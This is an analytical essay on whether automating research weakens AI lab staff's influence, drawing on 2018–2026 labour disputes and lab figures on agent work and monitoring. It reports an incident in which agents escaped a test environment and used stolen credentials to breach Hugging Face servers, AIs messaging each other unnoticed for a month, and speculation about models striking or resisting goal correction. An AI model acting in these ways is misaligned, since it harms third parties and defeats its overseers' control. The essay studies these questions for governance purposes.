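People rarely object to something without first asking someone they trust whether it is really a problem. They often know that person because one of them once helped the other with a tedious task, and AI agents now provide much of that help.

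At OpenAI, daily posts have fallen in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. The company knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the traffic. Attendance also fell in 2026 at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI's explanation, which it calls anecdotal, is that coding agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting.

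An Anthropic employee said work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors", which left colleagues a little indebted to each other and a little more aware of each other. Those ties might disappear as staff take their questions to Claude instead. In the employee's view, Claude is faster and leaves no one indebted, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration".

These remarks are weak evidence. The OpenAI channel was for technical problems, and a researcher who no longer waits two hours for an answer there may spend that time with colleagues. Anthropic chose the employee's comment from internal discussions and presents it as one person's view. Neither company has published any measure of whether its staff trust each other less or would be slower to back a colleague who objected.

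Some evidence points the other way. In a comment reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that many people there connect ChatGPT to the company's chat system but dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with a task they would happily do if the coworker asked. Apparently they still see a favour as something one person does for another. Staff can also still act together across companies. People at the major Western labs have signed a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark reprinted in a newsletter. But the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and co-founders of several labs, so the statement is weak evidence that staff would organise against their own leaders.

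If ties between staff do weaken, newcomers may be affected most. Existing friendships can survive colleagues asking each other fewer questions, but someone who joins a lab and takes every question to an AI agent has fewer chances to make friends or to learn from longer-serving colleagues which decisions staff have fought over.

### Sidelining people without wanting to silence them

Staff could lose influence this way even if no leader wants to be rid of critics. In a hypothetical lab, researchers meet every Monday to argue about which experiments to run. Agents begin to suggest experiments, and later run the cheap ones over the weekend, so the results are in before the meeting. A competitor drops its own meeting and saves a few days on each round of experiments. To keep up, the first lab starts to meet only once a month. Eventually the meeting becomes a briefing, and the researchers still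 have their jobs but no longer choose which experiments to run.

Labs have more reason to reduce human involvement if it makes the work worse as well as slower. A chess grandmaster who overrules a top program now usually weakens its play, and the same could become true of researchers who overrule AI systems. Stix and colleagues think that automated R&D may reduce human oversight gradually and unintentionally.

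They also expect competition to make labs more secretive. A lab that believes the first company to build human-level AI will take most of the market has a reason to keep its best models and results to itself. It could easily start keeping them from its own staff too, since any of them might move to a rival.

Automation may lead labs to hire more people for a while. As long as a lab is short of people to direct the work, automation makes each additional researcher more valuable, and each new hire is another person who could see what the lab is doing.

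Leaders may also choose to keep critics around them. Some want to hear when they are wrong. Others may realise that running a lab alone would make them vulnerable, since a rival or a government that wanted control would need to remove or threaten only one person. Labs also sometimes accept delays. After a security incident involving its agents in July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, though it doesn't say what part staff played in that decision.

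However, leaders in a close race will be much less willing to lose time waiting for critics to finish arguing than to spend money keeping them on the payroll.

### Who gains the influence

Top leaders are the obvious candidates to gain influence. In *The cybernetic CEO*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2025) quotes another writer's prediction that agents will give company leaders far more control over their teams. A chief executive who wants to change how something works now has to pass the order down through layers of people, and each layer can question it, soften it or let it drop. With agents, the executive could make the change directly. But no executive can read everything that thousands of agents produce, so whichever person or model decides which findings reach the top also gains influence.

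Whoever allocates compute may gain as much. Anthropic reports having far more new ideas and initiatives than it has the capacity to pursue. When ideas and labour are plentiful, the choice of which experiments get chips determines the direction of research. A safety team could have its agents design fifty good experiments but get the compute to run only two. At some labs a committee or a middle manager may make this choice, which could give a few employees below the top more influence than anyone at their level has now.

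Automation could make it easier for governments to take over a lab. If officials seized one today, the researchers might resign, whereas AI agents would keep working for whoever controlled them. But regulating a lab without seizing it might become harder. Boards, auditors and journalists learn much from people inside a lab, and without those people they would depend more on its official reports. Legal penalties may also become less effective. If the formally responsible executive merely approves what the models recommend, punishing that person does little to change what the lab does.

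In that situation the models themselves have gained influence. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) uses the term decision-handoff for people letting AI systems decide things, including cases where a person is technically still in the loop but in practice does whatever the AI recommends. An executive could get there gradually, by letting a model draft emails, then plans, and eventually approving the drafts without reading them closely. *Handoff* (2026), an entry on LessWrong, an internet forum where people discuss AI risk, gives as its main example a lab whose own AIs choose between research agendas and decide how to develop and deploy their successors.

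Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, explains why models that do most of a lab's work would have difficulty inheriting the staff's leverage. If the models went on strike, the lab could restore them from backups. The models would then have to win over the restored copies or rely on help from people. McCluskey imagines a model persuading well-known bloggers to call for a boycott because somebody at the company had lied to it. This might work once, but the company would probably respond by training later models to be more obedient.

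McCluskey had also argued that copies of a model could hardly communicate with each other. A later correction withdrew this point, because many AIs at OpenAI had exchanged messages for a month without anyone noticing. Backups remain an obstacle, though they help the lab only if it realises it needs them. McCluskey is unsure whether bargaining by models would be good, since it might restrain a reckless chief executive but might also let a model resist attempts to correct its goals.

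However, models can have influence without bargaining or wanting anything. A model that takes over a task also makes the small choices involved, following habits it acquired in training. If it tends to stop testing a little earlier than a careful engineer would, testing gets weaker across the whole lab without anyone having made a decision that staff could oppose. Because every copy of the model has the same habits, the people who shape its training would affect far more of these small choices than any employee does today.

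## What staff pressure on AI labs has achieved, 2018 to 2026

Staff at AI labs have clashed publicly with their leaders several times since 2018. If labs listen to staff because they need them, staff who are hard to replace should have won more of these disputes than others, and won bigger concessions.

The record is only a rough measure of what staff pressure has achieved. Journalists report open revolts, but they rarely hear about the manager who dropped a plan because two engineers disliked it, or about the many objections that had no effect. No similar lab went through the same period without staff pressure, so nobody knows what the leaders would have done otherwise. The people who describe these disputes also have an interest in them, since employees like to take credit for a change of course and executives prefer to say that they changed their own minds.

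### Before 2026

In 2018 Google's staff wanted the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They sent a letter with 3,000 signatures, and could also threaten resignations and bad publicity. Google declined to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Nolan (2026) writes in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that the employees' objections contributed to Google's decision, and that Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work. So the staff changed what Google did, but the Pentagon still got its analysis. Google gave up little money, since the contract was small for a company of its size, and in February 2025 it dropped the promise about weapons.

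Staff showed the most leverage at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. OpenAI would have lost nearly everyone who could build its models, while the staff would have lost fairly little, so both parts of the bargaining formula favoured them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal left the board.

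This was not a win for safety, because to get their chief executive back, the staff defeated the one body that could formally have overruled the company's leaders on safety grounds. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and never clearly said that safety was the issue. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a company valuation of roughly $86 billion. An almost unanimous staff can evidently beat a board, but no lab's staff is known to have united like that over a risky model.

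Safety staff at OpenAI had less success in 2024. In May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, resigned within hours of each other. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the compute the company had secured by mid-2023, but Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

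Staff got a much quicker result that month on a different matter. Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing stock they had already earned. Within days OpenAI dropped the practice and began to release former employees from the agreements. In June, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing their concerns. The newsletter Platformer noted in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that they gave few details of those concerns.

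OpenAI did not visibly increase resources for safety after two senior researchers resigned, but it reversed its position on exit agreements within days of one news story about them. I suspect this is largely because the agreements embarrassed OpenAI and it lost little by giving them up, while compute for the safety team would have been taken from other people's experiments.

### The Pentagon letter

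The first big dispute of 2026 began with Anthropic's leaders. The Pentagon wanted the company's models to be available for "all lawful use", and Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Staff at Google and OpenAI wanted the same limits at their own companies. In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked the two companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing those two uses (quoted in Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*).

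The appeal made strategic sense. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the same time. If all three companies refused, the Pentagon would have few good alternatives, but if one agreed, the other two would lose the business and the Pentagon would still get what it wanted, as it had after Google left Maven.

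Support grew quickly. The Decoder counted nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google early on, and reported that more than 100 Google AI employees had also written to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. The joint letter eventually had nearly 900 signatures. But it was an appeal to leaders, and the signatories had not said they would leave if it failed. They were also a far smaller share of the workforce than the OpenAI staff who revolted in 2023, because Google's parent company employs more than 180,000 people.

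OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, and Nolan writes that it seemingly accepted terms Anthropic had rejected. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had "deserved more deliberation than they got". The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously given only to foreign companies. When Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting it.

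The letter failed in its main aim at OpenAI. The signatories may have influenced details of the contract, but nothing public shows that they did. The government's treatment of Anthropic suggests why leaders resisted them. A company that refused would lose its contract and might face retaliation that could hurt the rest of its business. The likely loss of a few employees, however good, was small by comparison.

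Some weeks later, Google's staff went further and asked the company to reject all classified work, according to *Google Employees Say They Do Not Want to Fill the Gap*. Google was reportedly exploring its own Pentagon deal at the time. Staff argued that otherwise, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Secrecy would keep staff from knowing what their work was for, which would reduce their influence much as automation could.

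### A petition that the bosses signed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information they needed for a task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's invitation and published a detailed report in late August.

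About a week after the disclosure, lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the joint statement on slowing automated AI development that eventually attracted 1,171 signatures. They asked for government help in building the tools to "deliberately pace" such development, but not for a pause. They argued that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone.

Nearly half of the early signatories worked at Anthropic. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. (Three OpenAI employees later put their company's total at 394.) Almost a quarter of the signatories (267) were anonymous. Some may value their privacy, but others perhaps doubted that signing by name was safe, even though their leaders backed the petition.

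The labs' leaders backed the employees' call for a slowdown. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing AI development and hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement" (ABC7 San Francisco, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Altman said in a podcast interview that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

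It is hard to call the petition a victory over management, because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. The signatories made no threats, and a lab could agree with them without immediately giving anything up, because any slowdown would also bind its competitors. Huxiu's *More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic call for a brake on AI* (2026) reports that some critics suspected the leading companies of using regulation to change the rules in their own favour.

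Meta allows a rough comparison. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the petition too, but Huxiu reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came out against it the same day, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation is more dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition and Meta didn't, so each company's position matched its chief executive's. Staff may therefore have made little difference, but the comparison can't separate their influence from that of chief executives, because Meta also had far fewer signatories and people who worry about AI may choose to work for leaders who share their worries.

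Staff may have had more influence over the idea than over the endorsement. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "pacing", according to the letter that Wang and two colleagues wrote in October. If so, an employee well below the top leadership came up with the term Altman was using in interviews by July. Staff can have this kind of influence without any leverage, but they need to understand the research well enough to describe a problem before their leaders have a name for it.

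### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, most recently working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

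In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon argued both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, though he didn't accuse either of faking it. Coxon also argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He thought that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such technology.

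Coxon had almost no leverage. Anthropic had lost only one researcher, and he wasn't taking his skills to a competitor. Because he had already left, he also couldn't threaten to stop working. But he had credibility as an insider, which he strengthened by giving up money. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before he would have gained full rights to his stock options.

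The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) describes many messages inside Anthropic after the announcement. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), wrote publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

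One person's exit prompted colleagues who stayed to speak up, and they could say things that might have seemed disloyal a week earlier. This fits well with Hirschman's later point about East Germany.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei and Altman both called for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI planned to delay its share sale (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). On the same day, Altman promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Both chief executives had favoured some form of pacing since late July, when Altman gave the podcast interview and Amodei signed the petition. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack about a week before that. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, NPR, 2026) names both the resignation and the attack as the events that had caught the public's attention.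 The resignation probably affected when the two leaders spoke more than what they believed.

This kind of influence came from what Coxon had seen, so agents able to do his work would not have weakened it. But a lab with fewer researchers would have fewer people who could leave and give a credible account of what they had seen.

### A withdrawn donation and two state bills

The case that best fits leverage is a donation pledged by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. They paid the first half, but at the end of September 2026 the New York Times reported that they would not pay the rest. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, describes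 the backlash that preceded this decision as intense.

Some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised the group and wanted the company to stop resisting regulation. The argument inside the company had begun months earlier. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Garrison Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal chat messages, starts its account on 1 June, when the chief strategy officer showed employees a preview of a post about the company's views on AI policy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, eventually told staff that the donations had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

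The researchers could threaten to leave for Anthropic. An Emirati newspaper's account of the leaked messages was titled *Fearing an exodus of talent to Anthropic* (Emarat Al Youm, 2026). *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), the fullest account of researchers' influence that year, argues more generally that the best researchers have "enormous leverage over their employers" because they are in very short supply and competition for them drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people. Anthropic was an obvious place for unhappy OpenAI staff to go, and it was funding the other side of the political fight. It had given at least $40 million to a group that opposes one of the policies Leading the Future's allies favour,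 a federal law that would stop states from making their own AI rules.

Customers were angry too. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reported in June that Brockman was the largest donor in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump, and that boycott organisers claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel ChatGPT. If all of those people had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year. The real figure must be much lower, because many users pay nothing and many who sign a pledge don't follow through. But a large boycott and the threat of losing a few senior researchers could each have persuaded an executive that a political donation wasn't worth the trouble, and either could be described as a "distraction".

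The retreat had little visible effect on the elections. The group kept the couple's first $25 million and also received $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to Anue's *OpenAI's president gives $25 million to the anti-regulation camp* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. By 26 October the group had spent $7.4 million on general election races, and its network had reported $34 million in hand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). OpenAI described the couple's donations as personal, so strictly speaking, the staff had changed how one executive spent his own money.

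OpenAI recently backed an Illinois bill that requires transparency from AI developers and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Employees told Curi that they had helped push the company to work with lawmakers instead of resisting regulation and candidates who supported it. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged "a lot of debate" inside the company but attributed its policy positions to what it was seeing in its own technology and how quickly the technology was advancing.

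A source close to the Trump administration supported the employees' version, complaining to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which no longer led on policy. The source had no wish to flatter the researchers, but may have found it easier to blame them than to admit that the company's leaders now disagreed with the administration. A White House official disagreed with the source and called OpenAI an incredible partner. Other sources gave Curi a simpler explanation, that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it.

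Neither bill concerned a particular model, so this influence on safety direction is indirect. But a law requiring audits would still bind OpenAI if its researchers later lost their leverage.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October, the day after the news about Brockman's donation, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said its investigation had found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and so broke the trust its work requires. The Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI didn't say what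 the information was or who received it.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied with an open letter to OpenAI's internal safety bodies, including the board committee that oversees safety. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they maintain that they acted within the company's working norms at the time, and they give a separate account of each case.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had never run an investigation like it, and according to the letter, people were still writing internal policies as the work went on. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal, and that talking to METR was his job.

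Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning people can still follow their written reasoning well enough to catch bad behaviour. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

Wang's case was about her access to an email inbox, which an executive had given her for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

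All three deny giving the news site The Information a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also deny telling journalists about their own dismissals.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni thinks the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

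Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a written rule while doing what their colleagues do, particularly during an emergency. A company can also enforce a real rule more strictly against employees it finds inconvenient. To choose between the accounts, an outsider would need to know which policies OpenAI meant, what information left the company, and whether managers had let other employees do the same.

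The effect on other staff depends less on who is right. Korbak et al. write that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak and to work with outsiders in ways that were normal a month earlier. They are not neutral observers, but at least some staff have very likely become more careful. Employees who don't know what is allowed tend to avoid anything that might not be, and may stop calling outside experts to find out whether a worry is serious.

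That week, OpenAI's president gave way over a donation that highly paid researchers disliked, and the company dismissed three people who worked on safety. These outcomes are consistent with leverage protecting capabilities researchers much better than safety staff, but they don't establish it, because the disputes were about different conduct and OpenAI might well have dismissed a star researcher for a serious leak. Curi reads the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI will tolerate only so much dissent, which assumes that dissent was the reason.

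The letter ends by asking OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve the monitorability of its models, and reaffirm its open culture, with clear rules about how employees may work with outside organisations. Korbak and colleagues feared that the company would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The letter may have made it more embarrassing for OpenAI to back out, but Altman had made the promise three weeks before the dismissals became public.

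They close by reminding OpenAI that it "is nothing without its people". Hundreds of employees had posted those words in November 2023, when almost all of the company's staff were ready to leave.

### Why staff looked powerful while agents did much of the work

Curi concluded in October that some researchers had become nearly as influential as Altman and Amodei in setting the terms of the debate over AI safety and regulation. By then, AI agents were writing most of the code at the leading labs. This seems to be evidence against the idea that automation weakens staff.

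One explanation is that staff had become a temporary bottleneck. The worked example of the 100-researcher lab suggests that people who direct agents can be worth more to a lab than people who did all the work themselves. On this view, automation made the researchers powerful, and their power will fall once agents can direct research too. This explanation fits the very high pay, the fear of losing people to Anthropic, and the change from the failed Pentagon letter in the spring to the withdrawn donation in the autumn.

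But Curi's evidence for scarcity comes largely from the competition for talent in 2025, and top researchers were scarce long before agents did much of the work, as Belfield's 2020 account of their bargaining power shows. The bottleneck explanation needs evidence that a departure hurt a lab more in 2026 than two years earlier, and none of these episodes provides it. The change over the year also has another explanation. In the spring, staff were effectively opposing the US government, which could punish a company that refused it, whereas nobody with comparable power was insisting that Brockman pay the second $25 million.

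Public alarm explains the timing better. The labs' endorsement of pacing, the promise of access for evaluators and the retreat over the donation all came in the ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. An employee's warning carries more weight when the public has just seen the danger, because ignoring it then does the company more harm with customers and lawmakers. Alarm had been building since before July, with the boycott in June and a protest march in San Francisco on 11 July. Alarm can't be the full explanation, since OpenAI's staff were already arguing about politics by the start of June, but that private argument went on all summer and only produced its result in September.

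If alarm is the main cause of the rise in staff influence, automation has little to do with that rise. The influence could then fade in a year without alarming events, even if researchers were still scarce. It could also return after the next accident, as long as the public still believed some insiders.

Executives may also have changed their minds for their own reasons. They saw the same incidents as their staff and had more information about them. Amodei and several of OpenAI's research leaders signed the petition, and both chief executives had an interest in rules that would slow their rivals too. This explains the petition better than staff pressure does. It explains the donation less well, because Brockman mentioned a distraction to staff but, as far as is known, no change in his view of regulation.

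These causes can also work together. Suppose an executive is undecided about an audit bill. The incidents make opposition look bad, a senior researcher says over lunch that opposing the bill would be a reason to leave, and the executive supports it. If either the incidents or the researcher's comment had been missing, the executive might have decided differently. It would then be true both that the technology changed the company's position and that staff pressure did.

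I think alarm had the most influence on when labs acted, and that researchers had some leverage in the dispute over the donation because they were scarce. I'm less sure about the state bills, where the employees and the company give different, plausible accounts.

The puzzle is also smaller because the concessions that staff helped to win in 2026 were minor for the labs compared with delaying a model. They were public statements, support for two bills and the end of a donation. No lab is publicly known to have held back a model that year because its employees demanded it. OpenAI's signatories lost on the Pentagon contract, the issue on which giving in would have hurt a lab most.

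These disputes were also public, and automation may reduce staff influence mainly in places the public never sees. A researcher can help change a company's position on a California bill in the same month that agents take over choosing which tests to run and when to stop testing. Newspapers would report only the change in position, so staff could look more powerful than ever while losing much of their everyday influence over how the models are built.

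## What lab records show about automated work, hiring and pay

The labs' own figures should show some of this quieter change. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures in 2026 on how much of their research AI systems now do. Most of these figures measure the amount of work done, such as hours run or code written. Few cover who chooses the work, which matters at least as much to staff influence.

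### Agent hours and costs at OpenAI

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and the total includes agents that other agents start. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked.

The figure is only a loose measure of how much work agents do. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays come to 24.8 hours of running time, often with several agents working at once, so no single AI did three days of research in a day. Six hours spent on a failed fix add as much to the total as six hours spent on a successful one. OpenAI also counts everybody in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

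By August, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for the one at the 90th percentile. The average must be at least $235,000 a year per researcher, because the top tenth each use at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% at least $600. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its list prices.

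For comparison, Belfield's 2020 survey found that specialists with little or no industry experience earned $300,000 to $500,000, and by early 2025 the best researchers were earning $5 million or more. So the median researcher's agents probably cost much less than the researcher's pay. Agents for a researcher at the 90th percentile cost as much as several junior specialists, but less than one of the best researchers.

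A lab that spends $1.75 million a year on one researcher's agents presumably thinks that person directs them well. This spending is nearly twelve times the median, so leverage may be shifting towards a minority of heavy users. But some of them may have tasks that need a lot of computing, or may be wasteful.

OpenAI comes closer to measuring decisions by sorting its agents' output into six activities: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in all six between January and August. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and experiment monitoring have grown noticeably since.

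OpenAI measures output in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, so the tiny share for high-level planning can understate how much agents influence research decisions. An agent might write 100,000 tokens of code for one experiment and then 200 tokens recommending the next. The recommendation is only 0.2% of the output, but if the researcher accepts it without much thought, the agent has chosen the next experiment.

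The six-month record of human help is better evidence. People stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, which also means that in many of them nobody did. OpenAI used an AI grader to judge success and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Help counts the same whether a researcher changed an agent's whole approach or corrected a file name.

Chan, Winter and colleagues note that GPT-6 still can't do some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

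### What Claude does and chooses at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted into its shared codebase. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The company considers 80% a conservative figure, because some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools and its tracking has gaps. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a Google figure that AI generates half of the company's new code.

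These figures also measure who does the work, but whoever does the work makes many small choices. At Anthropic, people now type at most one in five merged lines of code. They can still change the rest by instructing Claude or reviewing what it wrote, if they notice something they want to change.

An experiment from April 2026 went further, because the agents also chose their own methods. They worked on a problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each attempt by how much of a gap it closed:

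$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. AI agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute.

The agents' cost advantage was small. Two researchers who each earn $500,000 a year cost about $20,000 a week. But a lab can start more agents the same afternoon, while hiring two more researchers may take months. The method the agents found didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

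People chose the safety research problem and wrote the scoring rules that defined success, and these are probably the decisions that matter most for the direction of safety work. But within those limits, the agents designed every experiment and did everything else that a junior safety researcher would normally do.

Anthropic tested judgment more directly with records of its researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It gave various models the session up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It favored Anthropic's best model as of November 2025 in 51% of comparisons, and the best model as of April 2026 in 64%.

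Anthropic selected those moments because they contained human mistakes, which favours the models. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

The two results can be combined. If researchers go wrong at a share $m$ of such moments, the model has the better suggestion this often:

$$0.64\,m + 0.20\,(1 - m)$$

The model would do better than the researchers at more than half of these moments only if the researchers went wrong more than 68% of the time. If they go wrong a quarter of the time, the model does better at 31% of moments. A lab that let the model make all these choices would therefore do worse, unless its researchers were usually wrong. It could gain a lot by asking the model for a second opinion, but somebody would need the research taste to recognise the good suggestions.

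All these moments came after a person had decided to start an investigation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite some evidence on the earlier choice of what to investigate, a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But a lab can't rely on benchmarks to decide whether to study deception or biological weapons next.

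### From 1% to 26% in half a year

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI R&D work by August. Chan, Winter and colleagues put the starting share at 1% in March, while IT Home's *Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts it at less than 1% in February.

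According to IT Home, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and agents carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (fully autonomous). No task was rated fully autonomous. AI counts as leading a task if it can do most of it from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises.

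When AI has a leading role, it does the work and makes many of the choices along the way, but a person still decides that the work should happen. The method relies on Claude to rate Claude, and it probably misses some human decisions, such as when a manager drops a project over lunch and leaves no record in Slack.

More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher. So nearly two-thirds of it was collaborative, meaning that people and agents shared the work, which is one level below AI-led. Much of this work could quickly become AI-led if agents improve a little, or if busy researchers stop contributing to tasks that agents can finish without them.

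According to the same publication, people see little of what agents do. In August 2026 an automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reads finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. It sends the 50 or so most serious, about one in 2,000 of those flagged, to people.

Engineers also watch the agents they start themselves, so many more people see the agents' work than those 50 transcripts suggest. But nobody could read all the other transcripts, and whoever decides what the monitors look for now has more influence over what the company notices than whoever reads the transcripts. A safety employee who makes that decision might have gained influence from automation.

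### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

Anthropic reported in its public Risk Report of August 2026 that its research was significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold in its policy. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was below this threshold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the real figure exceeded two.

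METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

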